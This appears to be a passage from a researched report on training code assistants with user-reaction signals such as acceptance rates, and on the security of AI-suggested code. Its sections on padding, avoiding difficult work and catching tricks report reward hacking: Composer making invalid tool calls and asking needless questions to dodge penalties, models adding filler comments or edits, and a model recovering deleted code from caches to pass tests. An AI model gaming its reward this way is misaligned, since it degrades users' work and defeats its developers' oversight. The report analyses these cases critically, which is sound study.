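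In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) describe a filter they built that relies on signals such as typing speed, pauses, undo commands and recent acceptances, without reading the code or the prompt. After they introduced it at their research centre, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the filter blocked 35% of requests.

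Only nine people used that tool regularly, and the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning the filter at random. Blocking requests also can't explain the whole rise in the acceptance rate. If the filter had blocked 35% of requests without blocking any suggestions users would have accepted, the rate would have reached only about 28%. The number of accepted suggestions grew from 427 to 486, although there were slightly fewer requests in the second period. Users must have been more willing to accept the suggestions they saw, perhaps because the timing was better or because they had grown used to the tool.

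Some actions show what a developer wants more clearly than acceptance does. De Moor and colleagues (2024) treated every completion that a developer requested with a keyboard shortcut as wanted, even if the developer then rejected it. These rejected completions made up 47% of the positive examples in the test data. If a filter were trained only on acceptance, all of them would have counted as examples of when not to show a suggestion.

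### Why JetBrains switches its filters off

JetBrains uses the two-stage approach in a commercial product. In the system de Moor and colleagues describe, a trigger model decides whether to request a completion, and a filter model decides whether to show the result. Both use CatBoost, software that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The trigger can use 120 features available at the start, such as typing speed. The filter has a few hundred more, covering the context the tool collected, the language model's run and the completion itself. JetBrains also applies fixed rules at this stage, such as hiding code that does not compile, so the decision does not rest on predicted acceptance alone.

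The team also tested larger models that read the code around the cursor. At some settings, these could block more completions while losing less of the code that users accepted. But they might respond too slowly on some users' computers, and they could memorize private code from their training data. JetBrains has therefore favoured the smaller models.

Training examples come from the usage logs, where accepted completions count as positive and ignored or rejected ones as negative. The evaluation data contained roughly 9 to 12 negative examples per positive one for the trigger and a little over 2 for the filter. The team tested the models on logs from four programming languages, setting them to lose 10% of the completions users had accepted and measuring how many requests the models could avoid.

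These labels become harder to collect once a filter is running, because users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see. Suppose users rejected most of the comments that an old language model wrote, and the filter learned to hide them. A new language model may write excellent comments, but the log will contain few accepted ones, so the next filter will probably hide them too. To avoid this bias, JetBrains has to disable its trigger and filter models while it gathers data to train new ones.

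Users then get all the unwanted suggestions back. De Moor and colleagues say this seriously harms the user experience and leaves them with a much smaller training set for the filter. The smaller training set may explain why, in their PHP tests, blocking completions with the trigger sometimes worked better than using the filter, even though the filter has more information.

A less disruptive method would show a random 2% of the suggestions that the filter would otherwise hide and count each response 50 times in training. Fewer users would see unwanted code, but the estimates would be noisier because they would be based on fewer responses.

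Even with unbiased labels, a filter can only remove suggestions, not improve the rest. Jackson and colleagues considered a separate filter for Cursor's Tab, but decided to train the completion model to avoid producing bad suggestions. This also let them use the model's existing knowledge of code to decide whether to show a suggestion.

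## Training models on live user reactions

Cursor's engineers wanted Tab to learn when not to make a suggestion, so they turned each user reaction into a reward and kept retraining the model while developers were using it. Jackson and colleagues point out that most makers of language models train on fixed datasets or the judgements of paid labellers, and release a new version every few months.

### A reward that makes silence worthwhile

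Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Jackson and colleagues describe a simple reward with this effect. The model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The same method works for any threshold t. The three rewards become 1 − t, −t and 0, and the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

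(1 − t)p − t(1 − p) = p − t

Suppose developers accept a certain type of suggestion 15% of the time, and the threshold is 25%. If Tab shows it 100 times, the 15 acceptances add 11.25 to the reward and the 85 rejections subtract 21.25, for a total of −10. Showing nothing would have scored 0, so training pushes the model towards showing nothing in such situations. Cursor does not train Tab to estimate p, though the model presumably estimates internally whether p is above the threshold.

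This reward is closely related to the formula that Mozannar and colleagues use for the time a suggestion saves. Their formula is equivalent to:

Time saved = (writing − editing) × (p − P*)

If Cursor sets t to the break-even probability P*, the average reward is proportional to the time saved, provided every accepted suggestion saves the same amount of work. In practice, that amount varies a great deal. With a threshold of 25%, a single word with a 90% chance of acceptance earns 0.65 on average, while a ten-line function with a 50% chance earns 0.25, even though the function may save far more typing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. The simple version depends only on whether the user accepts the suggestion, so an accepted suggestion with a bug earns the same 0.75 as a correct one.

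### How a key press changes the weights

Cursor adjusts Tab with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model acts partly at random. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction of the adjustment:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the situation (the code and the cursor position) and a for the action, which is either a particular suggestion or none. R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. J is the average reward, and ∇J is the change in the weights that raises J fastest. E means an average over many situations and actions.

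The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely. The reward sets the size and sign of this change. Accepting a suggestion gives a reward of 0.75, which makes that suggestion more likely, and rejecting it gives a reward of −0.25, which makes it less likely. Silence has a reward of 0 and causes no change by itself. But the probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so when a rejection makes a suggestion less likely, silence and the other suggestions become more likely.

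Once Tab has almost stopped making a certain type of suggestion, it receives almost no reactions to that type, so training will be slow to bring it back even if developers would now welcome an improved version. JetBrains switches off its filters during data collection to avoid the same problem.

The formula averages over actions that the current model would take, so the method needs data from that model, known as on-policy data. Suppose 10% of Tab's suggestions are unwanted comments, and one update reduces this to 2%. The old batch of data still has the 10% rate. If Cursor trained on that batch again, it would keep discouraging comments after most of the unwanted ones had gone, and might suppress useful comments too. Cursor therefore collects reactions to each new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, before the next update. A cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours brings in about 25 to 33 million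 requests, though many end without a visible suggestion.

Live users also react to only one suggestion at a time. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, has the model answer the same prompt several times and rewards each answer relative to the others. RLinf therefore could not use it for live feedback in its open-source version of Cursor's method, and instead adapted PPO, which limits how far one update can move the model. RLinf did not have enough real users for its experiment, so another language model judged the completions. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, overtaking one with 32 billion, which scored 6.5. The experiment shows that the training software works, but provides little evidence about live feedback.

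### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Cursor made the new Tab model its default in September 2025. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to about 537. If Jackson and colleagues meant 28 percentage points, acceptances in this example would rise to about 419.

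If the reported increase in acceptance rate is relative, the old model could have nearly matched it by withholding 21% of its suggestions, as long as users would have rejected all of those. Its acceptance rate would have risen by about 27%, since 1/0.79 is about 1.27. Tab may therefore have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. It may also have replaced some poor suggestions with better ones, while withholding a few that users would have accepted.

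Having fewer suggestions to reject helps people concentrate, but the figures do not show that Tab helped them write more code or finish more work. The accepted suggestions may have become longer and more accurate, or shorter and more obvious. Cursor published no figures on their length or on how much of the accepted code users kept.

GitHub's next edit suggestions, which can change existing code near the cursor as well as add new code, followed a similar pattern. GitHub A/B tested three 2025 releases against the versions they replaced. The last column of the table combines the two changes, assuming both are relative.

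| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edits, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| Copilot next edits, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1.1% |
| Copilot next edits, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

GitHub made the May model less eager because developers had complained about too many suggestions. The November model probably produced slightly fewer acceptances overall, despite its higher acceptance rate. GitHub trained these models without live rewards, so a company doesn't need live rewards to get results like Tab's.

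### From a key press to an agent's work

Cursor usually trains Composer, its coding agent, in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that the person using the agent is the hardest part to simulate, and that training on real interactions avoids this problem. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with the current model, and its software converts users' responses into signals. It combines these signals into rewards, which are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. After updating all of the model's weights, Cursor runs regression tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that the new version doesn't perform significantly worse on any of them. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version about five hours after the cycle began.

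Cursor has not published the full list of signals behind the reward, but part of it comes from the agent's edits. Whether an edit persists is a more informative signal than pressing Tab, because the user may have run the code before deciding to keep it. In the A/B test of Composer 1.5, persistence rose by only 2.28%, and Cursor gave no margin of error or time window. Users also sent fewer dissatisfied messages, perhaps partly because latency fell by 10.3%. The engineers also had to correct rewards that Composer had learned to exploit.

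Live reactions seem to account for a small part of Composer's ability. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main training of the next version. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and pretrained it further on code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks to reward correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice, with additional rewards for style and communication. The score on CursorBench rose from 36.0% for the original Kimi model to 61.3% for Composer 2. This score and the persistence of edits measure different things, but the simulated training clearly did much more than make small adjustments.

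A single reward for a long session also gives the model little information about which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more targeted method. If the agent calls a tool that does not exist, the training system inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to act as it would have with the hint. The announcement also describes using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, but does not mention live user reactions.

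### GitHub's use of graders

Tests can provide rewards for code, but a completion is often a fragment that cannot run by itself. For these cases, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends rewards based on a reference solution, such as how closely the completion resembles the code that a person originally wrote. GitHub instead uses a language model as a grader, which can recognize a good answer that differs from the original.

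After the late round of pretraining, GitHub fine-tuned its 2025 completion model on synthetic examples of filling gaps in code, because chat models tended to repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it. It then used reinforcement learning to reward valid syntax, relevance to the surrounding code, and suggestions that reduced manual work. A language model also scored candidates on quality, relevance and helpfulness before release.

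To build a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, GitHub first tried training on its own pull requests. The resulting model was too cautious and often did nothing. Pull requests contain finished changes but leave out the half-written and abandoned edits that came before them. They also contain almost no examples of when to leave code alone. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers and fine-tuned a model on them. It later added reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the grader, which could penalize bad edits as well as reward good ones.

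Recorded behaviour can also provide the reward directly. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot model that predicts which distant line a developer will want to edit next. In an A/B test, an early version increased the code written through next edit suggestions by 23%, but users rejected its distant suggestions more often than ordinary ones. The team added a reward for predictions close to where the developer's cursor eventually went, and a penalty for unnecessary jumps. Rejections then fell, and developers wrote more code through the feature. A plausible-looking suggestion has less influence on where a developer goes next than on whether they accept it.

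GitHub's latest published method uses acceptances in its grader. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that handles completions, nearby edits and distant edits. For each training task, the model produces eight answers, and the grader passes or fails each one. The training formula uses each answer's reward minus a baseline calculated from answers to the same task. For example, if a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and the baseline is the average of all eight scores, six passes give a baseline of 0.75. Each pass then counts as +0.25 and each failure as −0.75. A live user who sees only one suggestion cannot provide this comparison between answers.

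The team calibrated the grader on editing situations where developers had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion, or where no edit had been appropriate. An AI agent studied where the grader disagreed with these records and rewrote the grader's instructions, repeating the process 24 times. Missed good suggestions fell by 8.4% and wrongly approved bad ones by 1.1%, measured on the same examples the agent used to rewrite the instructions. Acceptances therefore influence the model's weights less directly than in Tab. The grader also applies its own criteria, and automatic checks can fail an answer that stops code from compiling, even if a developer might have accepted it.

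### Choosing a release is also optimization

Companies also use user reactions to choose which model version to release. GitHub releases a completion model only if A/B tests show statistically significant improvements, and its measures include acceptance and retained characters. For the 2025 model, the acceptance rate rose by 12% and the number of accepted and retained characters rose by 20%. *Mellum* (2025) describes a similar process at JetBrains, which fine-tunes its completion models and then evaluates them in production by acceptance rate and ratio of completed code.

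Selecting among trained models is a slower way to learn from users than updating one model with a policy gradient. GitHub tested nearly 30 next-edit models in the summer of 2025 before finding one good enough to replace the May release. Choosing one of 30 models provides at most five bits of information about what users want, because five yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the choice. Each policy-gradient update to Tab can draw on millions of user reactions.

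Choosing the best performer from many tests can also exaggerate its benefits. Gong and colleagues ran A/B tests on 24 candidate models and acknowledge that their published results come from the same tests they used to choose the winners. Suppose ten candidates are exactly as good as the current model, and each test has a margin of error of ±7.4%, the margin for accepted suggestions in the team's final test. The best-looking candidate would show a gain of about 6% on average by chance alone. The team reduced this risk by checking several measures and testing candidates by hand. Their final model and the accompanying editor changes cut dismissed suggestions by 10%, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the 12 measures they examined.

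The A/B tests also changed how the team trained the model. An early test removed Copilot's separate completion model and used a model trained for edits for all suggestions. Accepted suggestions fell by 22%, and accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by 19%. Without using live reinforcement learning, the team responded by adding examples of longer completions to the training data and a second grader to the reward to reject incomplete ones. The average insertion in an offline benchmark then grew from 38 to 59 characters.

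Users were sometimes reacting to the editor rather than the model. When the team stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in a different form, dismissals fell by 22% with no change to the model. A reward based on raw dismissals would have penalized the model for the editor's repetitions.

### Learning from the code users leave behind

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, uses a third approach, described in *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which trains its assistant CodeBuddy on the code that users finally leave in place. When CodeBuddy receives a request, the system records the text before and after the cursor. It tracks the gap between them until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then extracts its contents. A language model trims these to the part the developer needed at the time of the request, and another check removes faulty or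 unsafe examples. Tencent then fine-tunes CodeBuddy to produce the code in the remaining examples.

Training on the developer's finished code gives the model more information than training on rejections. If a developer ignores a suggestion and types a different function call, the rejection shows only that the suggestion was unwelcome, while the finished code shows which call the developer wanted. The company can also use ordinary fine-tuning, which does not need fresh data from the latest version of the model.

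Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of code written by AI rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. In relative terms, acceptance increased by 39% and the AI's share by only 9%. The team was changing its data methods throughout this period, so the figures show the combined effect of several changes. Acceptance also rose among outside users, from 25.0% to 37.6%, which suggests that the model had not just learned the habits of Tencent's staff.

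Code that stays in a file can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick workaround. If a developer accepts a flawed suggestion and opens another file before testing it, the flawed code may become a training example unless the automatic checks catch it.

### Whose reactions GitHub can use

GitHub's first Copilot models learned from public code and hand-written examples. A policy that took effect in April 2026 lets GitHub train on interactions from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users who have not opted out. The data can include accepted and modified suggestions, prompts, code around the cursor, file names, navigation patterns and ratings. The policy excludes business plans and repositories owned by enterprise customers. Students and teachers who receive Copilot Pro for free are also exempt, according to Heise's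 *Only with opt-out*.

GitHub does not train on the stored ("at rest") contents of private repositories, but it may train on code from them that Copilot processes while an individual subscriber is working. Under the new terms, subscribers who do not opt out give GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to train on their inputs and Copilot's outputs. GitHub says it will not give this data to outside model providers for their own training. In the UK and the European Economic Area, it relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require prior consent. Opting out stops collection from that point on.

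The people whose reactions train Copilot will therefore differ from the people who use it. Employees on a business plan may receive suggestions from a model tuned partly on the reactions of hobbyists and freelancers, whose projects and review standards may be quite different.

GitHub has not specified in its announcements how it will use acceptances in training. If it uses accepted code as a fine-tuning example, the model learns to reproduce that code, including any flaws. If it uses acceptances to calibrate a grader, accepted code can still fail the grader's other checks.

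## How a higher acceptance rate can leave users no better off

The acceptance rate is the fraction of suggestions that users accept, so it can rise without any improvement in the code. A tool can raise it by shortening suggestions, which makes each one easier to accept, or by withholding suggestions that users might reject. Other measures also have weaknesses. Counting characters encourages padding, and counting surviving edits encourages an agent to avoid difficult ones.

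### Shorter suggestions

The first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. Suppose a model writes a seven-line function, and each line independently has a 90% chance of being what the developer wants. The developer would accept the first line 90% of the time but the complete function only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A tool tuned for acceptance rate would therefore offer the function one line at a time. If one line is wrong, the log contains six acceptances out of seven instead of a single rejection. If all seven are right, the developer gets the same function either way, but has to wait for, read and accept seven suggestions instead of one.

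In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar and colleagues tested this idea with a model they trained on Copilot logs to predict acceptance from the prompt and the suggestion alone. They took 164 Python problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark that supplies a description and a correct solution for each problem. The median solution had seven lines. They used every possible beginning of each solution as a candidate, from the first token to the full solution. Each candidate was correct as far as it went, so the longest was normally the best choice.

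When the prompt contained only the description, the candidates with the highest predicted acceptance were spread almost evenly across all lengths. When it also contained one to three lines of the solution, the top candidate fell within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 if the spread had been even. For at least 40 problems, the top candidate was a single token.

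No developers took part in this test, and the model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown. If most of those were short, the model may have learned Copilot's tendencies as well as its users' preferences. But GitHub developed the same concern about short, simple suggestions after tuning the original Copilot for acceptance, and now warns that focusing narrowly on such a metric can produce results that "look good on paper" without making developers happy.

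A change to the editor alone can have a similar effect. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a feature that shows the beginning of a suggestion as soon as it arrives and reveals the rest gradually. When Gong and colleagues switched this feature off for some users, those users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions, partly because they saw fewer. The number of accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by only 1.3%, with a margin of error of 5.5 points, so the feature did not measurably increase the amount of code that users kept.

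Another of the team's A/B tests shows how a count of acceptances can mislead. The unified model replaced two older models, without the accompanying editor changes. Users saw 7.7% more suggestions and accepted about as many as before, but the number of characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%, and the number retained after five minutes fell by 11.6%. On average, each acceptance left roughly 16% less code after 30 seconds. This happened even though the extra grader rejected incomplete suggestions, such as a function's opening line without its body or a test that checks nothing. With the editor changes included, the fall in characters retained after 30 seconds shrank to 3.3% and was no longer statistically significant.

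### Fewer suggestions

JetBrains's A/B tests show how the acceptance rate can rise while users accept less code. The table lists the results de Moor and colleagues report for each filter and trigger model. Asterisks mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Model tested | Users in the two groups | Acceptance rate | Cancel rate | Ratio of completed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 151 and 127 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
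| Filter, Python | 111 and 94 | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | 95 and 62 | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 1,740 and 1,771 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

Suppose Java users originally saw 1,000 suggestions and accepted 310, in line with JetBrains's overall rate of 31%. If the number of acceptances fell in proportion to completed code, they would accept about 280 with the filter. The tool would have to show only about 617 suggestions to produce the reported rise in the acceptance rate. The rate would climb from 31% to 45% while users lost about 30 suggestions they would have accepted.

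Chance could explain the fall in completed code in any one of the small filter tests, but all three showed a fall, and the much larger trigger test found a smaller one that was statistically significant. De Moor and colleagues also saw this trade-off when they tested their models on old logs. This trade-off is expected, because a filter that makes mistakes will remove some code that users wanted.

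Losing some completed code may still be worthwhile if the tool interrupts people less. In Java, the rate of explicit cancellations fell by more than a third. GitHub's next-edit releases of May and November 2025 also showed fewer suggestions, and GitHub reports that the rate at which developers hid them fell by 20.0% and 25.6%. Some developers had asked for fewer suggestions, so they probably benefited. A company can't measure that benefit with the acceptance rate, because the rate rises whether the missing suggestions were annoying or useful.

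Other developers wanted more suggestions. Copilot now lets users choose low, medium or high "eagerness", which covers both how often the model makes a suggestion and how large each edit is. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026) demonstrate the settings in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*. The low setting builds a Python class through five small suggestions, while the high setting uses three larger ones and adds an error message for a case the developer has not reached yet. Small, infrequent suggestions tend to raise the acceptance rate, so a company that chose its default by that rate would tend to give everyone something like the low setting.

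A company that focuses on acceptance can also reject a useful feature. The distant edits that Duvvur and colleagues first tested would have looked worse than ordinary suggestions by that measure alone, even though users wrote more code with the edits.

### Padding

Rewarding longer suggestions creates the opposite problem. In an early round of reinforcement learning for its 2025 completion model, GitHub found that the model wrote overly long completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the designers did not want.

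GitHub did not publish the reward formula, but it must have favoured longer suggestions without separating useful code from filler. Comments could score well on GitHub's three stated criteria of quality, relevance and helpfulness because they rarely cause syntax errors, usually relate to the surrounding code, and appear to save the developer some typing. GitHub responded by penalizing unnecessary comments, but other filler, such as redundant checks, could still earn a reward.

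Measuring retention does not necessarily reveal padding either. Suppose a completion contains 40 characters of code and 60 of comments. If the developer accepts it and leaves it unchanged, all 100 characters count as retained. A busy developer has little reason to delete the comments because they do not break anything.

Gong and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded the number of edits. Their model can propose several edits in one answer, and the editor stores the later ones to show without another request. To encourage such answers, they tried adding a bonus to the grader's quality score, which ran from 0 to 1. In one version, an answer with a quality score of at least 0.7 gained 0.1 for two edits or 0.2 for three or more, while an answer with a single edit lost 0.1. Three edits with a quality score of 0.7 would therefore get 0.9, more than the 0.8 for a single edit with a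 quality score of 0.9.

Models trained with these bonuses learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. The team compared nine versions trained with a bonus and nine trained without one. The median number of edits per answer was 1.41 with the bonus and 1.33 without. A language model used records of developers' past decisions to evaluate the answers, and its median predicted acceptance rate was 30.7% with the bonus and 34.4% without. This comparison is weak evidence about the size of the effect because predicted rejections were also slightly lower with the bonus and the versions differed in other ways. The team dropped the bonus and let the grader decide how many edits an answer needed.

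### Avoiding difficult work

Cursor's Composer learned to avoid penalties on tasks it was likely to fail by making invalid tool calls. A tool call is an instruction in a fixed format that an agent uses to read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues explain that their training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward.

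Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. Trying the task has an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. A broken call removes the example from the training data, which is equivalent to a reward of 0, so training makes broken calls more likely. Tab learns to stay silent in much the same way, but the engineers intended that. They had accidentally let Composer avoid the penalty for failure, and they fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also has a reward of −1, trying the task becomes the better option.

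The second trick was harder to separate from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad edits by asking the user a clarifying question instead of writing code. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept favouring them over edits even when Composer was already asking too many. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize that share, though they do not give the new formula.

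An agent can raise its persistence rate, the share of its edits that users keep, by asking questions instead of attempting hard requests. Suppose Composer receives 100 requests and makes one edit for each. Users keep 90% of its edits on the 60 easy requests and 50% on the 40 hard ones, or 74 in total. If Composer only asks questions on the hard requests and makes no edits, users keep 54 edits out of 60. The persistence rate rises from 74% to 90%, but users lose 20 useful edits along with the 20 bad ones. The 2.28% rise in persistence that Cursor reported for Composer 1.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the number of edits also changed.

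### Whether users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulations, because a model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects users' reactions and converts them into rewards. But they argue that hacking is also more likely to be caught in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users who are trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training system.

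They add, correctly, that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. But reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want. In practice, correcting that failure depends on whether users' objections reveal it to engineers soon enough.

Users could see both of Composer's tricks almost immediately, since a broken tool call or a needless question interrupts the task. But their reactions did not automatically correct the training, because the system discarded examples with broken calls and did not penalize unnecessary questions. Engineers had to find the flaws and change the rules. They found the flaw involving questions by watching how often Composer edited code.

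Even obvious faults can fail to show up in the averages that companies monitor. In the second round of A/B tests for an earlier version of Copilot's unified model, two candidates met all the numerical criteria. Gong and colleagues then found in further testing that the candidates made suggestions too often, duplicated code and inserted lines in the wrong places. For example, a model might put a new password field before the email field instead of after it. Some users in the A/B test had probably seen such mistakes, but the mistakes had not changed the averages enough to cause concern. The team wrote 19 test cases to catch them in future.

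Companies can also find cheating without live users. In some simulated tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor removed a feature from a project and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and used it to recover a deleted function's signature, which lists its inputs and outputs. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor discovered both workarounds with AI monitoring tools.

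Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that users notice quickly and engineers can see in the data. Feedback on an edit from Composer usually arrives within an hour, which is long enough for a user to find that the code doesn't run. The argument is much less convincing for a bug that appears a month later. At one release every five hours, Cursor could have released 144 newer versions by then. Its training method needs reactions to the current version, so even a detailed complaint would arrive too late for the normal cycle. Engineers could still investigate it by hand. But if nobody notices the fault, as with a hidden security flaw, nobody complains, and the log records the edit as one the user kept.

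## Why insecure code gets accepted

A security flaw lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as reveal private data. Most flawed code works normally until somebody attacks it. A developer who accepts a flawed suggestion and tries it will usually see it do what they wanted, so the flaw has little effect on whether they accept or keep the code.

### Two versions of one query

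Suppose a developer is writing a JavaScript function that adds a student's name and age to a database. An assistant might suggest either of these lines:

```js
// Joins strings
db.run("INSERT INTO students (name, age) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");

// Uses parameters
db.run("INSERT INTO students (name, age) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

Both lines correctly store a record for a 20-year-old called Maria. The first line builds the command by joining pieces of text, so whatever is in the name becomes part of the command. The apostrophe in a name like O'Brien would end the quoted text early and cause an error. An attacker could add their own instructions in the same way, which is called SQL injection. The second line uses question marks as placeholders, and the database receives the command and the values separately, so it treats the name only as data.

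A developer who tests the function with the name Maria has no reason to prefer the second line. Finding the flaw also takes much longer than checking that the code looks right. In the earlier example based on Mozannar and colleagues' formula, accepting a suggestion saved 24 seconds. A security check might take two minutes, five times as long, because the developer has to find out where the name comes from and what other code does to it. Developers who skip the check finish sooner, and any harm may fall on their customers a year later.

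Many developers know that AI assistants can suggest insecure code. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a survey by the security company Snyk in which 56.4% of software professionals said that insecure suggestions were common. But developers can't tell from this general knowledge which suggestions are insecure.

### The first audits and user studies

Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave Copilot programming tasks where a security mistake was possible. About 40% of its suggestions contained a weakness listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. They found most of these with CodeQL, a static analysis tool that looks for dangerous patterns without running the code, and checked some types of weakness by hand. A 2023 replication found that the insecure share had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%.

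These rates depend heavily on the tasks. Another early audit used HumanEval, a set of small programming puzzles with few chances to make a security mistake, and found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of cases. Such audits also measure only what the model generates, not what developers would accept or fix.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the work of 47 people, most of them students. Of these, 33 could query OpenAI's Codex model and copy its answers, and the other 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The table shows how many gave a secure answer to each task.

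| Task | Language | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text | C | 21% | 14% |

The group without AI was so small that each person accounts for 7 percentage points. Perry and colleagues found some significant differences in simple comparisons, but no difference on an individual task stayed significant after they adjusted for participants' experience and the number of comparisons. Across all tasks, the effect narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056). For the database task in the example above, the researchers report that 36% of those with AI wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it, but their results table implies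 21% for the second group.

One participant in the study received a signing function with a missing import, added the import, wrote tests to check that the function worked, and submitted it with its security flaw intact. On every task, participants with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. On the folder task, participants who gave insecure answers rated their trust in the AI's ability to write secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who gave secure answers.

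Perry and colleagues also recorded how often participants copied the AI's output, which is close to an acceptance rate. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of outputs and those with it copied 7%, perhaps because SQL injection is a well-known danger. On the signing task, the two groups copied 15% and 17%, respectively. The most common flaw there came from a library's poor source of random numbers, which even an experienced reader may not notice in code that calls the library.

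In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half saw suggestions from a Codex model as they typed, much as in Copilot. Three researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading the submissions together. On average, the group with AI had fewer severe weaknesses per line of code. For functions that compiled, the researchers could rule out that this group's rate was more than 10% higher than that of the group without AI (p = 0.04).

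The comparison depends on the measure used. Severe weaknesses were slightly more common with AI, at 2.21 per compiling function compared with 2.09 without it. Sandoval and colleagues also traced each flaw in the AI group's code to its source. Students wrote 60% of the lines and introduced 63% of the flaws, so the AI's suggestions were about as flawed per line as the students' own code.

The two studies' results differ partly because they set different tasks. Mistakes in C often involve memory handling, and the students without AI already made about two severe ones per function, so AI had less room to make things worse. Perry and colleagues' only C task also gave mixed results. In their other tasks, security depended on choosing a safe library or knowing a particular rule. Some participants learned the rule for the folder task by searching the web, which people who already had an AI answer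 may have been less likely to do.

The studies also used different statistical tests. Sandoval and colleagues tested whether AI raised the rate of flaws by more than a tolerable amount, as a drug trial might do with side effects. Perry and colleagues tested for any difference in the share of secure answers. A modest increase in flaws could fall within the first study's tolerance and still show up as a difference in the second. Codex is far weaker than current models, so neither study is good evidence of how often today's assistants write insecure code. But it is still hard to judge a program's security by reading or running it.

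### Have newer models become safer?

Newer models have improved less at writing secure code than at writing working code, and their progress varies greatly by type of flaw. The longest series of comparable tests comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws and so has an interest in alarming results.

In the tests described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model completes 80 functions from comments describing what they should do. The tasks cover four programming languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. Each function has both a secure and an insecure solution, and the prompts don't mention security. Veracode then scans the results with its own static analysis tool.

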